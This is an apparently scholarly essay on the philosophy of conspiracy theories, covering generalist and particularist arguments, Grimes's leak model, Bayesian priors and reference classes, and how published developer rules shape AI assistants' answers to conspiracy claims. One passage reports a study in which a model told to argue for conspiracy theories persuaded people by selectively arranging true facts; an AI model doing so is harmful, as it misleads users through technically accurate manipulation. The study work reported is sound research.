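Harris adds a second inductive argument, that fitting the evidence is a poor sign that a conspiracy theory is true unless there are limits on how people may explain evidence away. Most false conspiracy theories can also fit the evidence, because believers can attribute any awkward fact to the conspirators.

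An important objection is that successful conspiracies are missing from the record. Boudry acknowledges the problem and notes that Basham treats it as a reason to take conspiracy theories more seriously. The objection weakens Harris's argument less than one might expect. A plot so well hidden that nobody suspects it cannot change the share of *theories* that are true, because there is no theory about it. The cases that matter are true theories that the authorities wrongly rejected. Suppose historians later confirmed 10 out of 1,000 rejected theories, and another 20 were true but never confirmed. The real share would be 3 per cent instead of 1, which is still low. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a real count. Any count would depend heavily on the judgment of the authorities whose reliability is in dispute.

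Choosing the reference class is a bigger difficulty. Particularists can object that claims about holograms and clones should not discredit more sensible allegations. Harris answers that we can only identify the sensible ones by examining them, and that a prior comes before the examination. That seems wrong, because we can tell without examining any evidence that a minister is more likely to have taken a bribe than to be a hologram. It would be better to base the prior for a bribery allegation on the record of similar allegations, which may have proved true fairly often.

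Harris has a stronger answer to people who distrust experts, which is to compare the authorities with the alternatives. Nutrition scientists often disagree and change their advice, so it might be unwise to believe everything they say. But it would still be sensible to doubt a claim about food that they all reject, unless someone has a better source.

Harris (2024) admits in *Where conspiracy theories come from, what they do, and what to do* that his position is awkward, because he recommends following expert consensus but rejects the apparent consensus among philosophers of conspiracy theories. In response, he argues that researchers in other fields disagree with those philosophers, and that a consensus is good evidence only if it survives criticism.

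Harris also rejects some grounds for suspicion. Russian media blamed Ukraine for shooting down flight MH17 in 2014, and another philosopher had suggested that a theory's origin in such a source is a reason to think it false. Harris disagrees because Russian media mix true allegations with false ones, so an allegation from them gives little reason to believe a claim but is not evidence against it.

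### Traces of a plot

Boudry starts from the philosopher David Lewis's idea that an event usually leaves many separate effects, and that a small fraction of them would be enough to show that it happened. A murderer leaves footprints, fingerprints and particles of skin, and wiping away one footprint does not remove the others. Conspirators have to plan and coordinate over time, so they should leave even more traces. This argument does not require a count of past theories.

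The real plot behind 9/11 left many traces. The CIA and the FBI had enough information between them to work out what al-Qaeda intended, but failed to share it. By about 9:30 on the evening of the attacks, the CIA's director could tell the president who was responsible. If the American government had instead brought down the towers with explosives, dozens or even hundreds of people would have needed weeks or months to prepare them. Yet nobody who worked in the buildings noticed any preparations, nobody has confessed, and thousands of motivated people have failed to find a document or a phone record. This lack of evidence is much more likely if the theory is false than if it is true, so it counts heavily against the theory.

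A lack of exposure is much weaker evidence against a conspiracy on the first day, when nobody has looked, and it is also weaker if the alleged plot was small. The Mafia or Fidel Castro might have arranged President Kennedy's assassination with only a few people. But the Warren Commission, the official inquiry, concluded that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, so believers have to explain how it missed or hid the truth, and then why nobody has exposed the commission. This is Keeley's growing plot again, and the growth weakens the claim because every new conspirator leaves traces that somebody should have found.

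Boudry adds that silence is weaker evidence in a dictatorship, where the authorities can intimidate witnesses and sabotage investigations. In a free country, a whistle-blower risks less and may even become famous.

Kurtis Hagen objects that conspiracy theories need not involve vast plots or superhuman conspirators. Boudry accepts this but says that they tend to end up that way over time. He also raises a harder problem, which is that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove if some groups can hide a large plot perfectly. He considers this thought a trap, because someone who credits conspirators with so much skill can never find evidence against them. That is a good reason to avoid thinking that way, but it does not prove that well-hidden plots are rare.

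The CIA's director ordered the destruction of the agency's MKUltra files in 1973, but a set of financial records survived elsewhere and came to light in 1977. That supports Boudry's claim that traces are hard to erase. But the programme had begun in 1953, so anyone who took the first twenty years of silence as proof that it didn't exist would have been wrong.

### A recipe for any event

Boudry also describes a recipe for making a conspiracy theory about any event. It is easy to apply to the *Ever Given*, which ran aground because of bad weather and piloting errors. A theorist would first call that explanation a cover story. If the official account had already involved a conspiracy, for instance by saboteurs, the theorist would say the saboteurs were a front for somebody else. The theorist would next look for gaps and contradictions, which exist because no account is complete, and then for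 someone who gained, such as oil traders or the owners of a rival route.

The remaining steps protect the theory. If there is no evidence against the traders, they were careful. If weather records show a strong wind, the traders falsified them. Anyone who objects is paid by the traders or believes their propaganda.

Boudry argues that people will produce a conspiracy theory whether or not there was a conspiracy, so the theory's existence is almost no evidence of whether there was one. He is right, but this supports the generalist less than it seems to, because such evidence, like the photograph of a long-lasting aircraft trail, should not change anyone's view in either direction. A particularist can therefore agree that a theory's popularity is not evidence for it, and still deny that being a conspiracy theory counts against it.

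Conspiracy claims deserve more suspicion when there are several rival theories about the same event. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61 per cent of Americans said that Oswald had not acted alone in killing Kennedy. But 13 per cent suspected the Mafia, 13 per cent the federal government, 7 per cent the CIA and 5 per cent Cuba. Even if there was a plot, most of these people were probably wrong about who was behind it. In documented conspiracies, by contrast, separate pieces of evidence usually point to the same culprits.

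Basham has claimed that conspiracy theories rarely last long without some interesting evidence. Boudry's counterexample is the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged record of a supposed Jewish plot to rule the world. *The Times* exposed the forgery in 1921, but publishers still reprint the book as genuine. The example refutes the idea that a theory's survival is a good sign, though some theories do last because they have some truth to them.

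### How soon would somebody talk?

Grimes, a physicist, tried to calculate how long a secret would last. He assumed that each conspirator has a small, constant chance of giving the plot away each year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to expose it. With *N* conspirators, a yearly leak probability *p* for each, and *t* years, the probability that the plot has come out is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

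The quantity φ is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year. The model leaves out discovery by outsiders, which would expose a secret sooner.

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three conspiracies that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available; and a scandal at the FBI laboratory. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. For PRISM he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 over six years, which gives a leak rate of about 4.09 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee rate is almost the same, while the FBI rate is about 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest of the three so that his estimate would favour the conspirators' ability to keep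 a secret.

For a faked moon landing, he assumed that all 411,000 people in NASA's peak workforce knew the secret. The chance that none of them leaks in a given year is about 19 per cent, so φ, the chance of at least one leak, is about 0.81. The probability of exposure reaches 95 per cent after 3.68 years. By the same formula, a much smaller plot of about 1,250 people could stay secret for ten years with only a 5 per cent risk of exposure, and one of 125 people could do so for a century at the same risk.

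The main weakness is that Grimes fitted the model only to conspiracies that were exposed. He concedes this may make the leak rate too high but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. They may not, because if nine similar programmes ran just as long and never leaked, the rate across all ten would be roughly a tenth of his estimate. Tuskegee is also an odd example of a secret, because the doctors published reports on it in medical journals.

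The headcounts also bias the estimates in opposite directions. Counting everyone at the NSA makes people look better at keeping secrets, so conspiracies seem easier to hide. Counting everyone at NASA makes the hoax seem much harder to hide, although a welder working on a rocket would not need to know that the landing was fake. If only 1,000 people knew, Grimes's formula puts the chance of exposure after fifty years at just 18 per cent. He replies that everyone who works with the data in a scientific fraud would have to know about it, because honest colleagues would otherwise discover it. That is reasonable for vaccines, which many independent researchers study, but less convincing for NASA's whole workforce.

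The original article also contained a mathematical error, which critics discussed in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). When conspirators died off over time, the calculated probability that the secret had already come out could fall, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing risk over time. The moon-landing figure for a constant number of conspirators did not change.

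Another problem with the article is that its results depend on the unit of time. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) calculated in weeks instead of years and found that a plot involving 886,640 drug-company employees would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 45 weeks. For the same number of people and almost the same leak rate, the earlier yearly formula gives about three years. The results differ because φ is a probability and cannot exceed one per unit of time. In the yearly version, even a plot that included everybody on Earth would take three years to reach 95 per cent. The exact times therefore deserve little trust, though it is hard to deny that secrets shared by very many people tend to come out sooner.

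### Noordhof's four features

Noordhof's sub-category generalism combines several of these ideas but does not rely on a track record or a calculation. He describes four features of conspiracy theories and argues that someone who is at least dimly aware that a theory has one of them makes a mistake in believing it, unless they have enough evidence to overcome the problem. Awareness matters because a patient who hears a false story about vaccines from a trusted doctor, and knows nothing more, has not reasoned badly in believing it.

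The first feature is that the theory contradicts a well-supported official account. The account needs the support of the authorities that society recognises on the subject, not just the government's word. Those authorities need only be more reliable than the other available sources. This feature stops counting if the government has too much control over who becomes an authority, as in a totalitarian state.

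Basham objects that we cannot know how much control a government has until we know whether it conspires to control us, so the argument assumes its own conclusion. Noordhof answers that totalitarian rule is hard to hide. He also thinks that people can ignore the authorities only if they have a positive reason to believe they live under such rule, and that the mere possibility is not enough.

The second feature is that most of the relevant experts reject the theory, provided they reached their views independently. If one expert defers to another, the two count as one. This test is especially useful where people have good reason to distrust the government. It can be hard to apply, since outsiders often cannot tell how independent the experts are.

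Noordhof calls the third feature counterevidence neutralisation. When a theory, together with ordinary assumptions about the world, implies that something happened and it did not, believers change the theory or the assumptions just enough to remove the conflict. Scientists do this too, but they normally look for new predictions that would test the change. For example, someone who says that conspirators destroyed the records could look for signs of the destruction. In the cases Noordhof has in mind, believers always adjust the theory and never look for such a test.

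The fourth feature, lack of explanatory constraint, concerns motives. Psychologists cannot predict in much detail what a particular person will do, but almost anyone can think of a motive that explains an action afterwards. Noordhof compares this to gossip. Two friends may find a clever explanation for a colleague's behaviour, but if they are sensible they will not be sure it is right. They can be more confident if they know the colleague very well or have a lot of testimony.

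Conspiracy theorists who write about shadowy officials can usually make them as skilled and loyal as the plot requires, and can forget that some conspirators would have found it profitable to talk.

Dentith also now accepts that some conspiracy theories have features that make them suspicious, but thinks these features only tell us which theories to investigate later or less urgently. We learn that a theory is false by investigating it. Noordhof agrees that people may investigate such a theory and even give it some credence. He denies only that they should believe it in the meantime, so in practice the two positions are quite close.

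A particularist might add that expert disagreement is evidence against a theory, and that particularists already take evidence into account. Noordhof replies that disagreement, like tiredness, also casts doubt on how the believer reached the conclusion. This reply works for the first two features. The third is harder to use from the start, because we first have to see how believers respond to contrary evidence. The same theory can be self-sealing for one believer and open to refutation for another, and an AI assistant can rarely tell from a one-line question which kind of believer is asking.

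### The cost of accusing people

Patrick Stokes agrees with particularists that nobody can reject every conspiracy theory as a class. But in *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*, he argues that they treat a conspiracy theory as just a type of explanation and overlook that conspiracy theorising is also a social practice, with its own history and stock explanations. Participants learn which villains to suspect and which stories to tell about them.

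After a terrorist attack or a mass shooting, some people quickly say that the government staged it with paid actors. People said the same about earlier attacks, so a listener who knows this history has a reason to doubt the new accusation before hearing the details. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* provided another ready-made story, which people have used to blame Jews for all sorts of events.

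Stokes also thinks we should be reluctant to entertain such claims because accusing people can wrong them. Someone who says that actors staged a shooting, for example, is calling the bereaved parents liars. He expects that, in practice, this reluctance will rule out serious investigation of a great many conspiracy theories.

Particularists reply that reluctance, like suspicion in general, can let real culprits escape. Basham and Dentith argue in *The Psychologists' Conspiracy Panic* that democracies need watchful citizens, and that conspiracy theorising is sometimes the right way to be watchful. Boudry shares Stokes's moral worries but points out that they cannot justify suspicion on their own, because if an accusation is probably true, the harm it does to the accused is a weak reason to ignore it.

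The moral argument therefore seems better suited to deciding what to say in public than what to believe. Its strength also depends on who is accused, because a false accusation can do terrible harm to a grieving family or a persecuted minority, while a large intelligence agency can usually defend itself.

*Corresponding Conspiracy Theory Theorists, Part III* (Dentith and Stokes, 2024) discusses a political reason for reluctance to accept conspiracy claims. When a government does something terrible, citizens sometimes protest that "this isn't who we are". That may be literally false, but it also reasserts a standard the government has broken. Similarly, a reluctant particularist in a fairly open democracy treats conspiracy as exceptional partly to keep it that way. This may be a good attitude for citizens, but it is not evidence about how often their governments conspire.

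### Which claims the arguments reach

Nearly all of these arguments apply easily to the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. It involves a large plot, experts reject it, and people have had more than fifty years to find evidence for it. The arguments of Keeley, Boudry and Grimes are strongest against claims like this, where many people would have had to keep quiet for a long time in a fairly open society. They are much weaker against an allegation that three executives fixed a price last year, and Boudry's is also weaker where a government can silence witnesses.

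Harris's induction applies to plots of any size, but it requires a consensus among the authorities. So it covers the claim that Covid-19 was designed as a weapon, but not the less settled claim that Chinese officials hid a laboratory accident. Noordhof's first two features have much the same limit. His other two can apply even where experts disagree, if believers explain away every contrary fact or rely on guesses about motives.

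The arguments for suspicion mostly don't apply to emerging claims, because on the first day there has been no time for a search and there is often no consensus. The grounding of the *Ever Given* was one exception. The authorities disagreed at first about the cause, but none of their explanations involved a plot, so Harris's induction already applied. On the first day after an assassination, the induction may have no comparable basis, leaving only Noordhof's warning about guessing at motives and Stokes's about accusing people. Both are reasons not to name a culprit yet, and they apply equally to officials who blame a foreign enemy before the evidence is in.

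## Can both sides be right?

Particularists and generalists agree that NASA did not fake the moon landings and that Nixon covered up Watergate, so it is unclear what they disagree about. Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025) conclude in *Genuine Generalism* that the dispute as it stands is "merely verbal", because each side is correct given what it means by "conspiracy theory". Under a neutral definition, conspiracy theories include Watergate, while under a pejorative one they are suspect from the outset.

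### A version that is not about words

Thorpe and Kallestrup then try to revive the debate by analysing the ordinary concept of a conspiracy theory, because ordinary usage gives a standard for calling one definition better than another. They think the best fit is a definition under which the testimony of "epistemic superiors", people better placed to know, undermines conspiracy theories. This definition implies that generalism is true.

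A man is sure that a mole on his back is harmless, but a dermatologist examines it and tells him it is not. After that testimony, he can no longer rely on his own reasoning, even if he finds no flaw in it. Someone who thinks aircraft trails are poison is in much the same position after learning what atmospheric scientists say about the trails.

In *Some problems with particularism*, Harris (2022) argues from a record of failed theories that nobody has properly counted. An argument from testimony doesn't need a count, but it does need someone who is better placed to know, and we have to look at the particular case to find out whether there is such a person. Nixon was better placed than any reporter to know whether he had joined a cover-up, but he denied it. On the day after an assassination, there may be nobody who is better placed to know what happened.

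*Contrarianism, conspiracy theories, and epistemic forgeries* raises a related difficulty for anyone who condemns conspiracy theories for opposing better official accounts. It argues that opposing an official account is irrational only if that account is as rigorous as it is supposed to be, and it presents three cases in which a conspiracy theory has no such official account to oppose. An assistant that adopted Thorpe and Kallestrup's definition would therefore have to check the quality of the expert testimony before calling something a conspiracy theory, which is much of what particularists ask for.

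### Dropping the labels

Boudry and Napolitano start from a similar diagnosis. They want to retire the words "generalist" and "particularist" and instead name people's views on how to define "conspiracy theory". "Neutralists" want a neutral definition, "colloquialists" want to keep the disapproval the phrase carries in everyday speech, and "eliminativists" want to stop using the phrase.

A neutralist can think that most bad conspiracy theories fail in the same few ways, while a colloquialist thinks each fails in its own way. This neutralist is more likely to judge a new claim by its resemblance to old ones, yet would be called a particularist under the old labels, and the colloquialist would be called a generalist.

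Dentith and Tsapos reply that particularists argue for their definitions rather than merely stipulate them. Dentith argues that someone who wants to find out what, if anything, is wrong with believing conspiracy theories should not begin with a definition that already includes the fault. Dentith and Tsapos also point out that particularists disagree among themselves, for instance about whether planning a surprise party is a conspiracy.

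Hill (2024), in *Where Are the Generalists?*, answers that disagreements among particularists do not show that particularists disagree with anybody else. He imagines someone who insists there is an important divide between believers in potatoes and believers in "xaxlops", and defends this by pointing out that potato believers disagree about how brown potatoes are. This is a good reply to the point about surprise parties.

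It does not answer a question from Patrick Brooks, one of several philosophers who commented on Dentith and Tsapos's article. Brooks asks what makes conspiracy theories irrational, if ordinary speakers do treat them that way. A likely answer is that they conflict with the official or expert story, which raises the question of whether it is always irrational to doubt that story. Looking in a dictionary will not settle that, and Thorpe and Kallestrup's proposal is best read as an attempt to do so.

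Another commenter, Alexios Stamatiadis-Bréhier, defends what he calls "local generalism". He agrees with Dentith that conspiracy theories, neutrally defined, are not faulty as a class. But he thinks some clusters of theories deserve suspicion because of how they came about, and that nobody needs to investigate every theory in them. Dentith and Tsapos say "No, but it's complicated" when asked whether any features reliably mark out bad theories, while Stamatiadis-Bréhier says "Yes, but it's complicated". The two answers are similar, but his seems better for anyone with many claims to assess.

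### How much is "some"?

Dentith had already offered the generalists a compromise in 2023, which was to add "some" to their claims. Some conspiracy theories are political propaganda, as Quassim Cassam says, and some conflict with genuine experts, as Harris says. Particularists can accept both claims and use the generalists' criticisms as guidelines when appraising a particular theory. The compromise does not work for Napolitano's earlier definition of a conspiracy theory as a belief in a conspiracy that the believer protects from all counterevidence. Dentith suggests finding another name for such beliefs.

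"Some" could mean one theory in a hundred or ninety-nine, and suspicion looks sensible only if it means "most" rather than "a few". Dentith recognises this problem and expects "burden tennis", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for each side repeatedly telling the other to prove its case. Dentith calls the question empirical but puts the burden of proof on the generalists, because their narrow definitions exclude the conspiracy theories that turned out to be warranted. That is a fair complaint about the definitions, but somebody who has to respond to a new claim now still needs at least a rough idea of the proportion.

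In a talk at the July 2026 AAP conference, Dentith and Pigden argued that generalist accounts cannot be "both true and telling". They say the mild initial scepticism that generalists now recommend is too weak to justify the dismissive attitude that Harris and others encourage. Whether Dentith and Pigden are right depends on how long a low starting probability stays low as evidence comes in, which can be calculated.

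### Combining the class with the evidence

Bayes' rule tells us how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because the claim is true in one case for every four in which it is false. The rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Bayes' rule has a place for what each side cares about. A claim's category can supply the starting odds that it is true, and the evidence specific to that claim supplies the likelihood ratio used to update those odds.

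Suppose a person gives a claim a 2 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 49. Then somebody finds a memorandum that is 50 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 50 to 49, or about 51 per cent. A second, independent item of the same strength makes them 2,500 to 49, or about 98 per cent. A person who had started at 20 per cent would be at about 93 per cent after one item and 99.8 per cent after two.

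| Starting probability | After one item | After two independent items |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 98% |
| 20% | 93% | 99.8% |

As in the earlier Watergate example, the gap between the two people is widest while the evidence is still coming in, and even then it is not very large. The odds at 20 per cent are about 12 times the odds at 2 per cent, so one more piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12 would make up for the difference in starting points.

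Dentith and Pigden are therefore about half right. A prior of 2 per cent doesn't justify refusing to look at a claim when one good document would raise its probability to 50 per cent, but it does justify disbelieving the claim until somebody produces that document. Most people who ask about a rumour want to know whether to believe it, so even a weak suspicion is useful to them.

Two officials who separately describe the same secret meeting may count as two independent items of evidence. Two newspapers that print the same official's story do not, because the second would probably have printed it whether or not it was true. The second newspaper's report therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the probability stays near 51 per cent. Anyone who treats the two reports as independent will reach 98 per cent and be badly overconfident.

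It also matters how somebody came by the evidence. A user might list three odd facts about an assassination: a guard went home early, a camera was broken and a witness changed her story. All three may be true. But a person who reads thousands of pages about any large event looking for oddities will find three whether or not there was a plot, so finding them hardly changes the odds of one. This is another form of Keeley's point about errant data. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that a model instructed to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information could still persuade some people, apparently by selecting and arranging true facts.

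Self-sealing claims are the extreme case. Suppose investigators search an archive for signs of a plot and find nothing, and a believer explains that the conspirators removed every document. Finding nothing is certain if this version of the theory is true and nearly certain if there was no plot, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay about the same. The believer can rightly say that the search doesn't refute this version, but can't count it as proof of a cover-up, because finding nothing would have to be more probable with the plot than without it.

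The believer can explain the failed search by saying that the conspirators emptied the archive, but this is an additional claim, and it may well be false even if there was a plot. If the probability of a plot was 2 per cent before the search, and only one plot in ten would have managed to remove every document, then the probability that there was a plot and the conspirators removed every document was 0.2 per cent. The search leaves that probability at about 0.2 per cent and rules out plots in which documents survived. The probability of any plot has therefore fallen by nine-tenths, even though the believer can answer every objection.

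### Where a prior could come from

The figures of 2 and 20 per cent are invented. A real prior has to come from past cases. As Dentith says, nobody can be suspicious of a kind of theory without first judging some examples of it on their evidence. Two sets of experiments on how AI changes people's beliefs also include a count of such cases.

In the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues had an automated fact-checking system score each participant's chosen conspiracy theory from 0 to 100. It scored 91 per cent of them below 40, which the researchers classed as false, and 2 per cent at 60 or above, which they classed as true. That 2 per cent may not be a sound prior for the next conspiracy theory.

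However, the researchers collected those claims by asking American adults, recruited online, to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model checked that each person's description was ambivalent, and each person then rated their confidence in a one-sentence summary of the theory. The researchers kept only people whose confidence was strictly between 25 and 75 per cent. Hardly anyone is unsure about Watergate, so this procedure will collect few conspiracies that are common knowledge. The researchers' definition also requires that a conspiracy is "not public knowledge", which excludes any theory that everyone has come to accept, so the theories that remain are bound to include few true ones.

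The scoring system used a Perplexity model that searches the web. The researchers report that its verdicts track those of professional fact-checkers, but it can only find what somebody has published. A real plot that nobody had yet exposed would have got a low score and ended up among the 91 per cent.

An earlier figure comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reports that 1.2 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that was unambiguously true. These participants rated their theory as more likely true than false. The figure comes from the second main study, in which participants read that such theories "often offer alternative explanations" to those that the public or official sources accept. That wording steers people away from naming any conspiracy that the authorities have admitted.

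GPT-4 Turbo then rated the plausibility of each theory on a five-point scale. It put 1.2 per cent in the most plausible category, and the researchers read these and found that all of them had happened, including MKUltra, the Gulf of Tonkin incident and ECHELON, a surveillance network run by the United States and its allies. The next category held another 5.9 per cent, a mixture of true statements and innocuous theories. So 1.2 per cent is better read as a minimum for the share of theories that are true, and the real share may be several times higher.

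Both figures count people, not theories. In the 2024 research, 310 participants, roughly one in seven, named a theory about President Kennedy's assassination, so a verdict on that one event affects the total far more than a verdict on a theory that only one person named. This is arguably the right way to count for an assistant, since it has to answer everyone who asks. But people can also ask an assistant about conspiracies they would probably never mention in a survey about conspiracy theories, such as whether an employer is hiding the results of a safety test.

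### Which class?

The 2024 researchers also gave some participants a questionnaire with 15 false conspiracy theories and 3 true ones. The share of true theories, 17 per cent, was simply a result of the researchers' decision to include three. Nobody would use that number as a prior, but the share on other lists also depends on how people chose the entries, and that is usually harder to see.

The plots that American prosecutors allege in federal indictments are conspiracy theories in the neutral sense. The September 1972 indictment of the Watergate burglars, for instance, charged them with conspiracy. About nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, and juries acquit very few of the others. The conviction rate is an imperfect measure of truth, because some innocent people plead guilty to avoid the risk of a long sentence. Still, the share of true claims in this class must be much closer to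 90 per cent than to 2 per cent.

The difference comes from how claims are screened before they enter the class. Prosecutors drop weak cases early, and a grand jury has to approve the charges, while anyone can post a theory on the internet. A prior based on indictments therefore already reflects a good deal of evidence. Someone who starts from that prior would count the same evidence twice if they also treated the indictment as a reason to believe the claim.

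Any claim belongs to many classes with different base rates, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which to use. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Suppose someone alleges that a drug company hid evidence of a medicine's side effects. The allegation might start with a probability of 2 per cent if it is classed with the conspiracy theories people name in surveys, but it should start much higher if it is classed with allegations that drug companies withheld safety data, because companies have done this. GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to charges that included failing to report safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia.

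Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This advice is sensible but hard to apply to conspiracy theories, because there are hardly any reliable statistics on them and each narrower class contains fewer cases. The narrowest class contains only the claim in question, so we would have to know whether the claim is true to work out its base rate.

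The two sides disagree less when the class of claims is narrower. Narrowing "conspiracy theories" to "allegations that a drug company withheld safety data" requires particular facts about the claim. A sub-category generalist will put those facts into the prior, while a particularist may start without a view and treat them as evidence. If both use each fact only once, they should reach roughly the same probability.

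Generalism does badly when it uses only the widest class, because the fact that a claim involves a conspiracy is nearly always the least informative thing known about it. Even in a one-line question, the user usually says who is supposed to have done what, which is enough to choose a better class. If several classes still seem reasonable, it makes sense to try the calculation with more than one prior. The choice of class does not matter if priors of, say, 2 per cent and 20 per cent lead to the same conclusion, but nobody should be very confident if they don't.

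### When the judge is an assistant

Boudry and Napolitano say that both sides can agree to judge claims on their individual merits, "depending on time and resource constraints". This is a serious reservation for people, who cannot look into every rumour they hear.

Lack of time gives an assistant with web search much less reason to reject a claim by its category, because the assistant can go through court judgments, inquiry reports and newspaper archives in seconds. The fact-checker whom Costello and colleagues hired for the 2024 research examined 128 statements, while the automated system used for the first three of the 2026 experiments checked 95,707.

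But searching the record is only part of an investigation. Police, senators and judges uncovered the Watergate conspiracy by making people testify and hand over tapes. An assistant in the autumn of 1972 could have read about the campaign money in the burglar's bank account, but would then have had to wait for further reporting. It could not have questioned John Dean or promised a nervous official anonymity. In Dentith's community of inquiry, an assistant would be useful mainly for finding and comparing documents.

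How much an empty search counts against a claim depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if the claim were true. Suppose a government were poisoning its population from airliners. The programme would need chemicals, tanks and maintenance crews at hundreds of airports, and independent scientists could test the air and soil. If a search would have a 90 per cent chance of finding solid evidence, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, which lowers the claim's probability from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent.

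Now suppose that someone in 1960 had heard that the CIA was giving people LSD without their knowledge. The story was true, but a search of everything published by then would almost certainly have found no proof. If the chance of finding any was 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio of an empty search is 0.95, and the claim's probability would fall only from 20 per cent to 19. An assistant that answered "there is no evidence for this" in both cases would be accurate both times, but the user in 1960 would have learned almost nothing. It is more useful to ask whether the public record would contain evidence of the event if it had happened.

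Searches can also make a claim look better supported than it is. If ten pages all rest on one press release, they count as one piece of evidence. A model's memory of its training data is not an independent check either, since that data may have included the same pages. Human readers face these problems too, but they usually notice when they have read the same article ten times.

Finally, an assistant is asked about the same claim again and again, which is partly an advantage. A developer could have people investigate a common claim thoroughly, keep the findings with their date and sources, and reopen the question only when new evidence appears, much as Dentith suggests for fluoride in the water supply. A person would hardly do that much work for a question that comes up once.

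A bad prior is also more serious when many people rely on the same assistant. People who judge rumours for themselves make different mistakes, and can argue one another out of some of them. If a widely used assistant puts a claim in the wrong class, everyone who asks it may get the same wrong answer. Some of them will repeat it in articles and posts. Later searches will find those pages, which will look like independent confirmation unless somebody has kept track of where the answer came from.

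## How do AI assistants treat conspiracy claims now?

How often an assistant misclassifies a claim depends partly on its developer's instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, publish documents on how their models should behave, and both now tell the models to judge claims by the evidence. Researchers who tested seven chatbots in late 2024 found much less consistent behaviour than those documents call for.

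### The developers' written rules

An early rule came close to judging conspiracy claims by category. Anthropic (2023) published a list of principles from an experiment in drafting a model's rules with the public. Under one of them, the model should choose the response that "least expands on conspiracy theories or violence". If "conspiracy theories" is read neutrally, the model should prefer a short answer about MKUltra to a full one. The principle just before it favours the response that most acknowledges more than one correct answer, which could easily favour the fuller answer.

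By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, has no special rule for conspiracy theories in its list of honesty properties. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match the evidence, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". An assistant following this rule could believe the CIA's surviving financial records over the agency's denial.

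A generalist could accept the rule too, since it only stops an official denial from settling the matter by itself. Calibration also requires a prior, and Anthropic does not say where Claude should get it.

Anthropic also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and condemns "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to avoid controversy. An assistant would break this rule by calling the chemtrail question "complicated" to avoid annoying anyone, but not by admitting real uncertainty about an unsolved murder.

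The ban on deception covers lies, selective emphasis and misleading statements that are technically true. That would rule out arranging accurate facts to suggest a plot that probably never happened. It applies equally to debunking. If a user asked about CIA drug experiments and the assistant debunked only false rumours about the agency, the user would be misinformed even if every sentence were true.

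Claude may answer within a framework if the context makes the framework clear. For example, Anthropic says Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. By the same reasoning, Claude could explain why QAnon followers cared about 17 flags without first refuting QAnon. A question like "What is in chemtrails?" is harder, because the user may well think chemtrails exist.

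OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) separates factual questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", from matters of taste and morality. Under the spec, the assistant should answer factual questions from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where no valid opposing view exists, it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality". It may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not condemn the theory wholesale or try to persuade the user.

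On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants the assistant to give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Acceptance and evidence usually match, but they differ in the cases that particularists care about most. In the autumn of 1972, for example, the evidence against Nixon's campaign was already stronger than public opinion reflected. OpenAI does not say whether acceptance or evidence should count for more.

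OpenAI argues, under the heading "No topic is off limits", that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is itself an agenda because it implicitly endorses the status quo. In its example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI says the assistant should describe the protests and massacre of 1989 and mention that China censors discussion of them. It should not refuse, or give a guidebook history of the square that leaves out the massacre. This case is easy because there is plenty of evidence outside China, but the model still has to contradict a government.

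The nearest thing to guidance on emerging claims is an OpenAI example in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and neither company has explained. OpenAI's preferred answer reports what has been suggested, offers another possible motive and notes that there is no official confirmation. OpenAI rejects answers that state a motive as fact or dismiss the question as "just speculation". An assistant could answer questions about a recent assassination in much the same way, though naming a possible murderer is much more serious than guessing at a commercial motive.

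OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confidently right, right but hedged, no answer, wrong but hedged, and confidently wrong. Confidently denying a real conspiracy therefore ranks as low as confidently asserting an imaginary one.

### The flat-Earth example

Anyone who thinks the Earth is flat has to suppose that space agencies are hiding its true shape, though the shape of the Earth is not itself a conspiracy claim. OpenAI has used this example since its first draft, and the changes to it give a fair idea of how the company's thinking has changed.

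OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) uses a flat-Earth claim to illustrate the principle "Don't try to change anyone's mind". When a user says the Earth is flat, the ideal reply is that some people believe this, but the scientific consensus is that the Earth is roughly a sphere. If the user insists, the assistant should say that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade them. OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle in particular because it was unsure how much responsibility a model has to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

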